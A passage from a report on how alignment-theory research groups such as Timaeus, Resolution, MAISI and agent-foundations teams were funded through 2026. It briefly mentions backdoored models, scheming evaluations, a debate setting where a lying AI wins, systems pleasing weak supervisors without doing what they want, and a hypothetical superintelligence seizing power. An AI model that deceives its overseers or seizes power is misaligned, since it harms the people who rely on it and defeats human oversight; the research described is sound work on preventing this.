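Sources differ on what Open Philanthropy gave next. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000, dated January 2025. Manifund reports two grants in 2025, one of $2 million and one of $1.5 million. The $1.5 million grant is close to the Good Ventures total, but the Good Ventures record has no $2 million grant.

It is unlikely that both sums were available at the start of the year, because Timaeus (2025) put its funding for 2025 at around $2.5 million. That is enough for the recorded grants and about $0.9 million from other sources, but not for another $2 million. Open Philanthropy may have made a larger grant later in the year, or one that covered later years. Its support in 2025 was therefore at least $1.56 million and perhaps as much as $3.5 million.

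By then the team had grown from four people to eight. Reaching this point had taken 17 months and about $1.2 million in smaller grants. Timaeus had started with a conference and a plan. A few months after the launch, it had measurements on small networks and had revised one of its claims. Larger networks didn't change in the sharp "phase transitions" the founders had looked for, so Timaeus began to write of "developmental stages". Its largest measurements were on models with hundreds of millions of parameters in mid-2024 and billions by early 2025, when a few hundred samples were often enough for a consistent estimate.

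Good Ventures says only that the work could lead to valuable applications in alignment, a general reason that doesn't let outsiders tell which result mattered. But the order of events is consistent with a cautious funder that waited until a method worked on models of a realistic size.

Timaeus also changed what it offered to do. In 2023 it proposed to test whether a theory was true, but in 2024 it promised four projects on current safety problems, including a detector for "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Hoogland's closing report of August 2026 shows that Timaeus carried out little of the 2024 plan as proposed. It did not build the detector, though other researchers succeeded with a closely related method, and it never started a project on jailbreaks. It did not publish its work on evaluations, although some of the ideas were used in a paper that UK AISI funded. The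 project on deceptive alignment led to a position paper and then to research that continues.

Hoogland blamed the funding shortfall and the usual changes of priority in research. Both explanations are plausible, and the team was productive on other things. Still, a funder that paid only for completed milestones would have counted most of this as failure. Coefficient Giving soon backed the group on a far larger scale through Resolution.

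### Simplex

Adam Shai's organisation, Simplex, starts from a question in physics about what an observer must remember to predict a source as well as possible. Suppose a source prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss, and repeats this cycle. If a reader starts at a random point and sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the coin toss, because the toss gives a 1 only half the time. If the next symbol is also a 1, the second 1 must be the toss, and a 0 must follow. If the next symbol is a 0, it is equally likely to be the toss or the start of a new cycle.

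The best predictor therefore keeps a set of probabilities about the source's hidden position and updates them with each new symbol. Computational mechanics describes all the sets of probabilities a predictor could reach and how the symbols lead from one to another. Simplex looks for the same structure in the activations of trained networks. If a network's internal state matches a structure that researchers can calculate in advance, they have some idea of what to expect before they look inside.

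PIBBSS was the first backer, supporting Shai as an affiliate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then recommended $74,000 for Simplex in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $647,000 in 2026, of which $250,000 came from Jaan Tallinn and $397,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Simplex may have received larger grants from other funders in between, so it may have waited less than two years for substantial funding.

### LawZero and Atlas Computing

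LawZero began without a stage of small grants. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024, a year before LawZero's launch, Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. The money was for a project called Safe AI for Humanity, which seems to have been LawZero's forerunner. The grant came through SFF's Initiative Committee rather than the S-process, and was about twice the total SFF recommended for Timaeus in its rounds from 2023 to 2026.

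LawZero started with about $30 million, according to press reports at its launch in June 2025, and its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. This was roughly 200 times what Timaeus started with. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, since LawZero wants to build a new kind of AI system and Timaeus mostly measured existing ones. Even so, LawZero's Scientist AI was an untested research proposal at launch, and an unknown founder would have had great trouble raising a tenth of the sum on that evidence.

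Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that works on tools for formal verification, doesn't appear on SFF's lists from 2023 to 2025. SFF recommended $2,776,000 for Atlas in 2026, more than it recommended for Timaeus over four years. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps set up new research organisations, receives the money on Atlas's behalf. The timing suggests that formal verification had become easier to support, as AI systems learned to write proofs and ARIA also put money into the field.

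In 2025 SFF described a $202,000 award to James Payor simply as support for his research. In 2026 it described a similar sum as support for "Formal Verification Foundations Research". The new label may only be more exact, but theorists have a reason to describe their work in terms that funders currently favour.

### Who pays first

The first money for Timaeus and Simplex came from people who already knew the founders' work. Another small first grant went to philosophy of mind rather than alignment. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund.

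Mowshowitz argues that donors should look for these cases. A large funder has probably already taken any opportunity that is obviously good to everyone, and the obvious ones that remain may have gone unfunded for a reason. A donor who knows something other funders don't can avoid this problem. Manifund (2025) similarly advises its regrantors to fund people, not projects. Gleave's comment shows that funding people is almost the only option for theory, but it doesn't help people outside the regrantors' networks.

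Experimental groups seem to find a large funder sooner. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, launched in May 2023 with eight people. By the time Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 later that year, it already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, more than Timaeus raised in its first 17 months. This compares only two organisations, and Apollo was twice Timaeus's size at launch. Apollo also offered a service that AI companies wanted, and later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A group that measures learning coefficients has no obvious customers, so it depends on donors for much longer.

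The Long-Term Future Fund, one of Timaeus's early supporters, is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, which accepts applications at any time and starts with about $1 million. The old fund recommended $13 million across 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $40,000 each, so the new fund's starting money would pay for roughly 25 grants of that size. EA Funds hopes to raise much more, and expects a lot of new philanthropic money to reach the field.

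### What a reputation changes

Murfet had a university position and a long list of publications, and Shai had a doctorate and more than a decade of experience in neuroscience. Even so, both of their organisations began with only enough money to pay a few people for a year.

Only a few months later, Open Philanthropy granted the University of Texas $1.65 million for Scott Aaronson's work on complexity theory, slightly more than the recorded grants to Timaeus. There is no sign that he needed a series of small grants first. He was already one of the best-known theorists in his subject and had spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, so a funder that couldn't judge the mathematics had plenty of other evidence about him.

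Bengio and Aaronson seem to have attracted funding through their reputations, whereas Timaeus needed 17 months of results. Two cases are too few to establish a rule.

Researchers with university posts can wait for funding more easily than the staff of a new nonprofit, who have to find other work when the money runs out. Without the money that SFF and the Manifund donors gave it in 2024, Timaeus would have run out of funds in the same month that Open Philanthropy's grants were dated.

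### The founders nobody hears about

These histories cover only organisations that survived. If ten groups had each started in 2023 with $143,000 and nine had broken up within a year, the public record would look much as it does now. The 17 months that Timaeus waited is one successful group's experience, so it can't be taken as typical.

Published acceptance rates give some idea of how many failed applications are missing from the public record. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023*, a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund, that the fund had accepted 37.4% of applications, counting those it rejected without a full review. With 327 grants paid, that implies about 870 applications and 550 rejections in 16 months. Most of the applicants were probably not founding organisations, and the fund doesn't publish the names of those it rejects. Of the 327 recipients, 52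 asked the fund to leave their grants out of its public reports.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists the grants that SFF's evaluators would have added with another $5 million or $15 million. With the larger sum, for example, they would have given ALTER, the former host of Vanessa Kosoy's research, a further $260,000, about three times the most it could receive from the actual round. The list helps donors who want to fill those funding gaps, but it omits ideas that none of the evaluators valued.

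An organisation's absence from later grant lists doesn't show what happened to it. Orthogonal, a small agent-foundations group, received $55,000 from SFF in 2023 and appears in none of the rounds since. It may have closed, found money elsewhere or stopped applying. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but these will also cover only the applicants it accepted.

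## Can alignment theory be funded on the scale of a large laboratory?

Timaeus began in 2023 with about $143,000. In 2026 its founders joined researchers from UK AISI to start Resolution, a nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving granted up to $160 million. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund and about twice ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also gave an initial $10 million to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman started with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley.

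### How Resolution formed

Resolution launched under the name Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch on 15 June and described the two groups of researchers joining forces, so the merger dates from the launch. The founders changed the name two weeks after the launch because a friend's formal verification start-up was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Irving was using the new name by 29 June, when Tom Reed recorded an interview with him. Built In Charlotte's company profile, *Resolution*, dates the founding to May, which may refer to preparations before the launch.

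Geoffrey Irving had been UK AISI's chief scientist. His co-founders included Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured mathematics post to work at Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million.

Coefficient Giving offered slightly more. Resolution reported that the grant consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, whereas Timaeus had waited 17 months for its first large grant.

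Theorists are usually cheap to employ because they need little equipment. Timaeus expected to spend about $2.5 million on a team of eight in 2025, or just over $300,000 each. At that rate, 60 people would cost about $19 million a year, and the base funding alone would last nearly six years. Resolution's staff will cost more, since it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, and it also plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research and on processors for small and medium-sized experiments. It has ruled out large training runs.

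### Why company experiments may not be enough

AI companies watch how their models behave in training and testing, correct what they dislike and expect the good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Resolution wants good reasons to expect a safe outcome before anyone trains a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. Its founders doubt that the companies' experiments can provide those reasons, because people can still mostly judge the work of the systems being studied.

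In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving gave two examples of behaviour that didn't carry over from one situation to another. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely, but it would also write racist poems. His other example was a program that learns the board game Go by playing only one weak opponent. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. People supervising a system that has overtaken them are in the weak opponent's position, and the system may learn to satisfy them without doing what they want.

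Others expect more capable models to generalise better. Irving said he was already arguing about this with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, when both worked at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. He accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but thinks companies rely on it too much.

Companies can also correct their mistakes as they go, but Irving argues that this works better for capability than for alignment. Suppose each new generation of superintelligent systems has a 20% chance of turning out weak and a 20% chance of seizing power. Over five generations, a company would expect one to be weak, which it would notice and fix. The chance of getting through all five without a seizure of power would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument is less worrying if dangerous systems will first fail in small, visible ways.

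Irving described three ways to study a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can train models as close to it as possible, as companies do. They can design small experiments to bring out a problem they expect later. Or they can make a mathematical model of the future system and work out what would happen. Resolution intends to concentrate on the last two.

The mathematics could help with cases like the earlier example of a debate over 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false. If the honest debater has time to check only 50 steps, it will find the flaw one time in 20, so a judge who accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw will side with the liar 19 times in 20. A judge who instead rejects every argument that is too long to check will also reject honest ones.

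According to Irving, today's models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, so experiments on them may never reach this problem. Theorists can define debaters of any strength and ask which rules would protect the judge. But an experimenter, Beth Barnes, discovered the problem at OpenAI, where she had people debate physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several other weaknesses in the rules before finding this one, which she couldn't fix.

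### A portfolio of theory and experiment

Resolution knows of no approach that is very likely to succeed alone, so it plans to pursue several at once and hopes that one or two will be enough. One is to develop a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, which Timaeus studies. Another is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which state that a training procedure becomes acceptably safe if it runs long enough on enough data.

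For example, suppose theorists proved that after *n* training debates a system's chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most 10/√*n*. The limit would be 10% after 10,000 debates, 1% after a million and 0.1% after 100 million. Theorists have proved results of this general kind for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to do so. Instead, it plans to assume that training behaves in certain ways, prove a guarantee based on that assumption, and then try to make real training match the assumption as closely as possible.

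Resolution's founders also think that work in one area can fill gaps in another. Singular learning theory might show when during training a model is easiest to influence, but not what to teach it then. Debate might help people decide what to teach. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy in some version of debate, and learning theorists could then ask whether training would find it. If separate groups exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only about six exchanges. Faster exchange is one of Resolution's main reasons for putting these groups in one organisation. Another is security, since companies may refuse to share unreleased models with small nonprofits that can't protect them.

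The disadvantage is that approaches in one organisation can fail together. Suppose Resolution pursues five approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one succeeds 41% of the time. Suppose instead that all five depend on automated research, which has a 50% chance of working, and that each then has an independent 20% chance of success. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%. Shared tools make every approach cheaper but the portfolio less diverse than its list of subjects suggests.

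Resolution tries to limit this with a federated structure. Research directors will choose their teams' direction, culture and staff, though all will report to Irving. He told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't move everything to one favoured approach even if time looked short, partly because each extra dollar spent on an approach usually adds less than the one before.

### Why proofs might make automated research easier to check

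AI systems can already produce research ideas, experiments and mathematical arguments faster than people can read them. Much of this output will be wrong, so an organisation that automates research needs efficient ways to discard bad work. Resolution believes theory provides one. Its launch post values a proof at a thousand experiments and a "pseudo-proof", an argument short of full rigour, at hundreds.

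An experiment can mislead because of chance, a badly chosen measure or a test that the real system will never face. Theory fails for other reasons, so an idea that passes both kinds of check is more likely to be sound. Suppose AI assistants propose 1,000 ideas for making training safer, 10 of them good. An experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. A theoretical check passes 60% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones.

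| | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the experiment | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| After both checks | About 5 | About 1 | 84% |

The experiment alone would leave researchers with about 59 ideas, nine of them good, while adding the theoretical check would leave six or seven, most of them good. This result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both relied on the assumption that a system can't tell when someone is testing it, for instance, bad ideas could pass both.

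Irving also said that AI models are better at tasks a program can check, such as formal proofs. He wants people to spend their time choosing definitions and ways of modelling a problem, while AI systems suggest conjectures, prove them or look for counterexamples.

One of Irving's examples of such a problem is to build a simple mathematical model in which an AI system learns from text, generates its own training data and learns from that, over and over. He would like it to reproduce two experimental findings. If researchers train a model to prefer owls and then train another model on lists of numbers that the first one wrote, the second can come to prefer owls too. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators. If the simple model reproduced both effects, researchers could use it to study which training procedures would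 preserve good traits and which would lose them.

This would be a quick way to test many procedures, but nobody has found the right simple model yet. Irving thinks there could be easy discoveries because so few people have looked. He also thinks fast progress is more likely if the mathematics turns out to be shallow. If it needs decades of deep theory, he expects Resolution to be in serious trouble, because he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years.

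### Visiting mathematicians

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with engineers and researchers who build the most advanced models, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 8 September 2026). The first full research semester starts in January 2027.

Tsimerman, MAISI's scientific director and a professor at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he planned to leave the university and work on safety at OpenAI. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he founded MAISI instead. Hemmadi, however, described him as being on leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. MAISI will cooperate with OpenAI and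 other AI companies.

He has a low opinion of current safety practice. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports him saying that developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and mostly stop there if it stays good for long enough. He would prefer controlled tests in which a model can't take certain actions until some other condition holds, though he admits that this is much easier said than done. He is known in mathematics largely for connecting distant subjects. He used a concept from mathematical logic to make progress in algebraic geometry, and MAISI gives other mathematicians a chance to try something similar with AI.

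The institute will work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lecturers, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Where necessary, it will save time by publishing lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review. Tsimerman said MAISI would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened.

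| | Resolution | MAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Coefficient Giving | $108m, plus $52m with conditions | $10m to start |
| People | 40–80 full-time staff within two years | Up to 30 visiting faculty in a semester |
| Main expense besides people | AI systems and processors | None announced |
| How it plans to speed up research | Automation and frequent contact between teams | Teaching mathematicians the existing theory quickly |

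There seems to be demand for such visits. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a similar programme for nearly six weeks in late 2025. Its organisers wrote in *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way in. Since then AI systems have begun to prove theorems that might once have made a mathematician's career. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior researchers leaving for AI companies and others asking what they should do now.

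A semester is short for research, and many visitors will probably return to their old subjects. But professors who continue can bring in doctoral students. If six of 30 visitors continued, they would outnumber the people who worked on Kosoy's and Wentworth's agendas combined in 2023. Their students would need several years to produce much, so MAISI's design makes more sense if superintelligence is a decade away, while Resolution's makes more sense if Irving is right that it is two or three years away. Funding both is reasonable while the timeline is unknown, especially as MAISI costs much less.

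### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now and also provided MAISI's first funding, so a change in its priorities could put both organisations in difficulty at once. About a third of Resolution's grant is conditional, which gives Coefficient Giving some influence over how quickly Resolution hires and what it spends on computing. Such conditions are normal protection for a donor, but Coefficient Giving warned in its 2025 call that it might be unable to judge some speculative research.

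Resolution replies that it will look for other large donors once it has shown some success, and Jackson reports that MAISI is already looking for more. Resolution mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth that Anthropic's stock market listing could create. That money would reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving. But Resolution stays outside AI companies partly because it might need to warn the public loudly that alignment is failing, so it should be careful about relying on fortunes that come from the companies it might criticise.

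### Taking researchers from other groups

Resolution also took experienced people from the UK AISI team that had run the Alignment Project, and few others could replace them. Irving said he left for family reasons, because his partner was better off in the United States, but that does not explain why his colleagues left. He also told 80,000 Hours that UK AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones, and that many safety researchers at AI companies should move into government. By his argument, the British government has lost the kind of people it most needs.

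Smaller groups could also lose people to Resolution, which admits that the field has too few experienced researchers to found new teams and that its recruiting may make the shortage worse. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. In return, it intends to publish openly by default, share its automation tools where security allows, and encourage donors to support smaller organisations. The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants.

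These offers are useful, but none of them trains anyone. Resolution says it wants ideas for how the field could create posts for younger researchers, so at launch it had described the problem well but had no solution. MAISI takes fewer people from existing alignment groups because it mainly recruits mathematicians who weren't working on alignment.

### Will automation work in time?

Resolution's founders point to two signs that AI systems can now help. Coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments practical. AI has also started to settle open problems in mathematics, including Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. However, that problem was already precisely stated, unlike many in alignment theory.

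*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving himself co-wrote, describes how automated research could go wrong. Companies can improve capabilities step by step because they can measure them. Alignment researchers have to judge vaguer evidence about systems that don't exist yet, and AI systems can make errors in those judgements that are very hard to spot. In its launch post, Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honestly trying to help.

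Resolution plans to start modestly, with people and AI systems building up results together instead of leaving the systems to run alone. It will have models from different developers check each other's work, and record how experienced researchers make choices so that AI systems can learn from them. These plans are sensible, but so far they are only intentions. An early test would be whether Resolution can show that its teams produce more correct results with automation than similar teams do without it. Counting papers or proofs wouldn't be enough, since an automated laboratory could produce thousands that don't matter.

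### Are the models too simple to matter?

A theorem about a simplified AI system may reveal little about a real one. Resolution concedes that its theories and proofs will be "toy", and that further experiments would always be needed, even after a formal proof.

The experience of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit working on alignment theory, is a reason for caution. *ARC's research agenda* reports that David Matolcsi, who worked there from late 2023 to early 2025, gives its full plan almost no chance of success. By his account, ARC's own researchers usually put the chance at 10–20%. Two of them, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, don't dispute the obstacles he describes but disagree with him about whether anyone can overcome them. The researchers' range is close to the 10% assumed for each of Resolution's approaches in the earlier example. If Matolcsi's estimate is nearer the truth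 for theory in general, five such approaches together would still have little chance.

Irving replies with an analogy from physics. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without describing every atom in it, and he hopes that a theory of AI systems can likewise leave out most of their details. The comparison is too favourable to alignment theory, because engineers could test their theory on real beams before anyone had to rely on it, whereas alignment theorists will have to test theirs on weaker AI systems and hope it still holds for stronger ones.

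Simple models are more useful for showing that a method fails. If a form of debate can't protect the judge even when theorists make every assumption in its favour, nobody should expect it to work in practice. Irving therefore wants Resolution to celebrate obstacles as much as solutions, as complexity theorists do with famous results showing why certain methods can't settle the hardest questions in their subject. But a failure in a simple model only counts against a method if the simplifications make its task easier. A form of debate that fails against an opponent far stronger than any real AI system might still be safe to use.

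A correct and relevant result would still have to change what companies do. Resolution's launch post says that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how developers train the largest models. Irving hopes to give companies evidence that one algorithm overcomes a known obstacle and another doesn't, and they could then test this on their own systems. He thinks the algorithms that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. Companies racing each other would be reluctant to use them, but he thinks even slight government pressure to coordinate could overcome that reluctance.

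## Did any of the money reach agent foundations?

Agent foundations received some money, but in small sums and largely from one donor. It should be counted separately from other theoretical work because a funder can spend heavily on theory without supporting it. A complexity theorist or an economist who takes up alignment still has a department, journals and colleagues who can vouch for a proof, while agent foundations has almost none of these. Most of its results appear on forums such as LessWrong, and many of the people who work on it live from grant to grant.

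### What a grant would buy

Dovetail, a small group that works only on agent foundations, lists projects for newcomers (Dovetail, 2025). One starts from a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd about the information a controller must have.

A motor can turn a dial by any number of steps, and the dial is equally likely to start in any of eight positions. Without a sensor, every final position is equally likely. If a sensor detects which half the dial is in, the motor can always bring it into the first half, which leaves four possibilities. To bring the dial to position 0 every time, the sensor must identify the exact starting position, which takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits. The theorem generalises this by showing that each bit a controller receives lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove blindly. An observer who always finds the dial at 0 can therefore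 infer that the mechanism has been taking in information, which is a first step towards saying what distinguishes an agent from a rock.

The theorem covers a single action and measures only uncertainty about the dial's final position, so a motor that always leaves the dial at the useless position 5 scores as well as one that always reaches 0. Dovetail wants someone to extend the result to many steps, or to replace uncertainty with a measure of how useful the outcome is.

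Another project concerns a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who proved that a system able to achieve every goal in a certain large set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. The idea is to learn what a system knows from its choices. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. The system must choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times in ten pushes or that it opens more than *k* times. If it always picks the likelier goal and, as *k* increases, first switches to "at most" when *k* is 7, the door must open on roughly 65% to 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

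Few real systems face such a wide range of goals, so Dovetail wants a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists a talk by fellow Santiago Cifuentes on extending the theorem to systems that act partly at random and see only part of their world. Dovetail pays the equivalent of £36,000 a year for this work, which needs no laboratory and almost no computing.

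### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy programme, which it judged in December 2020 to have largely failed. It kept its agent-foundations team the same size over the next two years. According to MIRI (2024), it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving towards public awareness and governance in 2023.

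MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time". It had relatively more hope in international agreements to halt frontier AI for a very long time. Communication and policy were now its top priority, though it said it was still supporting several technical programmes. At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team left to work independently, according to *MIRI updates*. The team included Scott Garrabrant, who had shared a first prize in Christiano's contest.

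His co-winner, Abram Demski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding. MIRI's decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list has no award in either man's name, though both could have received money through another organisation.

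### The small groups

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a post from that May, set out a plan to write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if a system pursued it, then design an AI system that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and wrote in *Orthogonal* of hoping to run a fellowship if the group raised enough money. SFF's only grant to the group was $55,000 in 2023, and it isn't clear whether the fellowship ever ran.

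Dovetail began with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes how its founder spent the first part. Fourteen people applied, and three of them became fellows, along with a fourth person the founder already knew. By mid-February 2025 the four had received about $24,000 at $25 an hour, for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or half a working year for one person. They spent most of their three months learning the subject.

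ARIA then gave Dovetail one of its "opportunity seeds", grants outside its main programmes. ARIA capped these awards at £500,000 and expected most to be smaller (*Mathematics for Safe AI funding call*). It hasn't published the size of Dovetail's grant, but a year's pay for five people at Dovetail's rate would be £180,000. The money let Dovetail offer some of its 2025 fellows a full year. Dovetail recruited again in spring 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the posts to its students. This time its funding conditions restricted the posts to UK residents, and it promised extensions only if money allowed (Dovetail, 2026).

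Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has had the widest range of funders. Among other things, it studies what Kosoy calls traps, mistakes that an agent can't undo. Many theorems in reinforcement learning prove that a learner will eventually do nearly as well as one that knew its environment from the start, because it can try everything and recover. But if an agent must press one of two unmarked buttons, and one of them destroys the building, it has to choose before it has any evidence. Whatever rule it uses, it has at least a 50% chance of disaster under one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons. Kosoy wants a theory of what a rational agent should do in such situations, along with theories of how agents reason about their own reasoning and about each other.

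ALTER (2024) reported that it was splitting off this work, which now belongs to Kosoy's Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy's Manifund appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, puts the cost of the work over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from ARIA, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one, drawn at random, decides where it goes. Kosoy wanted to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

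### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The largest sum for agent foundations came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), with Jaan Tallinn's money. SFF doesn't label its awards by field, so they are classified here by what is known of each recipient's research.

| Recipient | SFF award, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | $244,000 |
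| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $128,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,795,000** |

Payor and Live Theory are debatable inclusions, and without them the total is $1,465,000. Either way, agent foundations received 4–5% of the $34.3 million round. Its share by number was larger, with eight awards in a round that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts as backing 89 organisations. SFF also recommended $1,607,000, most of it as a matching pledge, for MIRI, which had moved to policy and communication. MIRI thus stood to receive almost as much as everyone in the table combined.

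This funding looks precarious because a different panel of evaluators might have led to a much smaller total. The panel included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who openly favours agent foundations. The three evaluators on the round's fairness track recommended nothing for anyone in the table.

Money for training is harder to trace. Iliad's course includes agent foundations, and MATS has offered a stream mentored by Kosoy, but neither organisation has published what it spent on this subject alone.

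### What the other award lists contain

| Programme | Awards | Clearly agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI theory | 22 | 1, now closed |
| ARIA, opportunity seeds | 15 | At least 1 |
| Alignment Project | 60 | None of the ten described earlier |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, to December 2024 | 12 | None, but two are close |
| Open Philanthropy, one page from early 2025 | 25 | None |

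Kosoy's was the only agent foundations project in Dalrymple's programme. Dalrymple had set aside up to £3.5 million for the theory teams' first year, an average of up to about £159,000 for each of the 22 teams. The seed projects in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* include Dovetail and a borderline case, Francis Rhys Ward's attempt to formalise eliciting latent knowledge. UK AISI did not list agent foundations among its eleven areas, though its section on learning theory comes close. Some of the 50 awards not described earlier could also be for agent foundations. NSF's rules excluded the subject.

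Funders have been willing to pay for work on some questions close to agent foundations when established academics were asking them. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave grants to Vincent Conitzer, partly for decision theory, and Joseph Halpern, for a definition of intention. Together, these grants exceed SFF's largest award for agent foundations. Dalrymple also funded Fernando Rosas at Sussex to work out which details a model of the world can safely leave out, a question close to Wentworth's natural abstractions.

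### Neglect, or a fair verdict?

Supporters of agent foundations can point to Open Philanthropy's admission that it might not recognise useful conceptual work. Donors who understand the subject have reason to follow Mowshowitz's advice and fund work that others can't judge. Short grants are also poorly suited to the subject, as Dovetail's first fellowship shows.

Ryan Kidd made a more limited case in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought some of this basic research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if things went worse than he expected, for example if AI systems couldn't help with alignment research or their abilities jumped suddenly.

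Another reading is that the work has produced little. Dovetail's founder wrote of having no result after three years of research, and observed that other people had repeatedly won funding and used it badly. The field is also partly responsible for its own obscurity, since funders can hardly be blamed for missing results that nobody has submitted for review. The same founder thinks the alignment community around LessWrong is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues.

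MIRI's withdrawal supports this second reading less than it seems to. Its leaders lost hope in technical alignment as a whole, and they thought most researchers elsewhere were avoiding the central difficulties. That is a judgement about how much time is left, and it doesn't support funding experiments instead. Opinions of the team also differed inside MIRI. In the comments on MIRI (2025), a fundraising post, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Neither that employee nor a founder with a low opinion of their own output is a neutral judge.

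Doubts about whether agent foundations research can produce results quickly enough are reasonable on the evidence, and anyone who expects superintelligence within three years has a good case for spending elsewhere. The evidence that funders have considered the ideas and rejected them is much weaker. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered five results from a single organisation, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published anything comparable since.

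### What would change their minds

MIRI has said that technical research might produce results if policy gave it more time. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think people should first enhance their own intelligence, so a larger research budget wouldn't persuade them. Judging by his reasons, Kidd would put more weight on basic research if advanced AI seemed further off.

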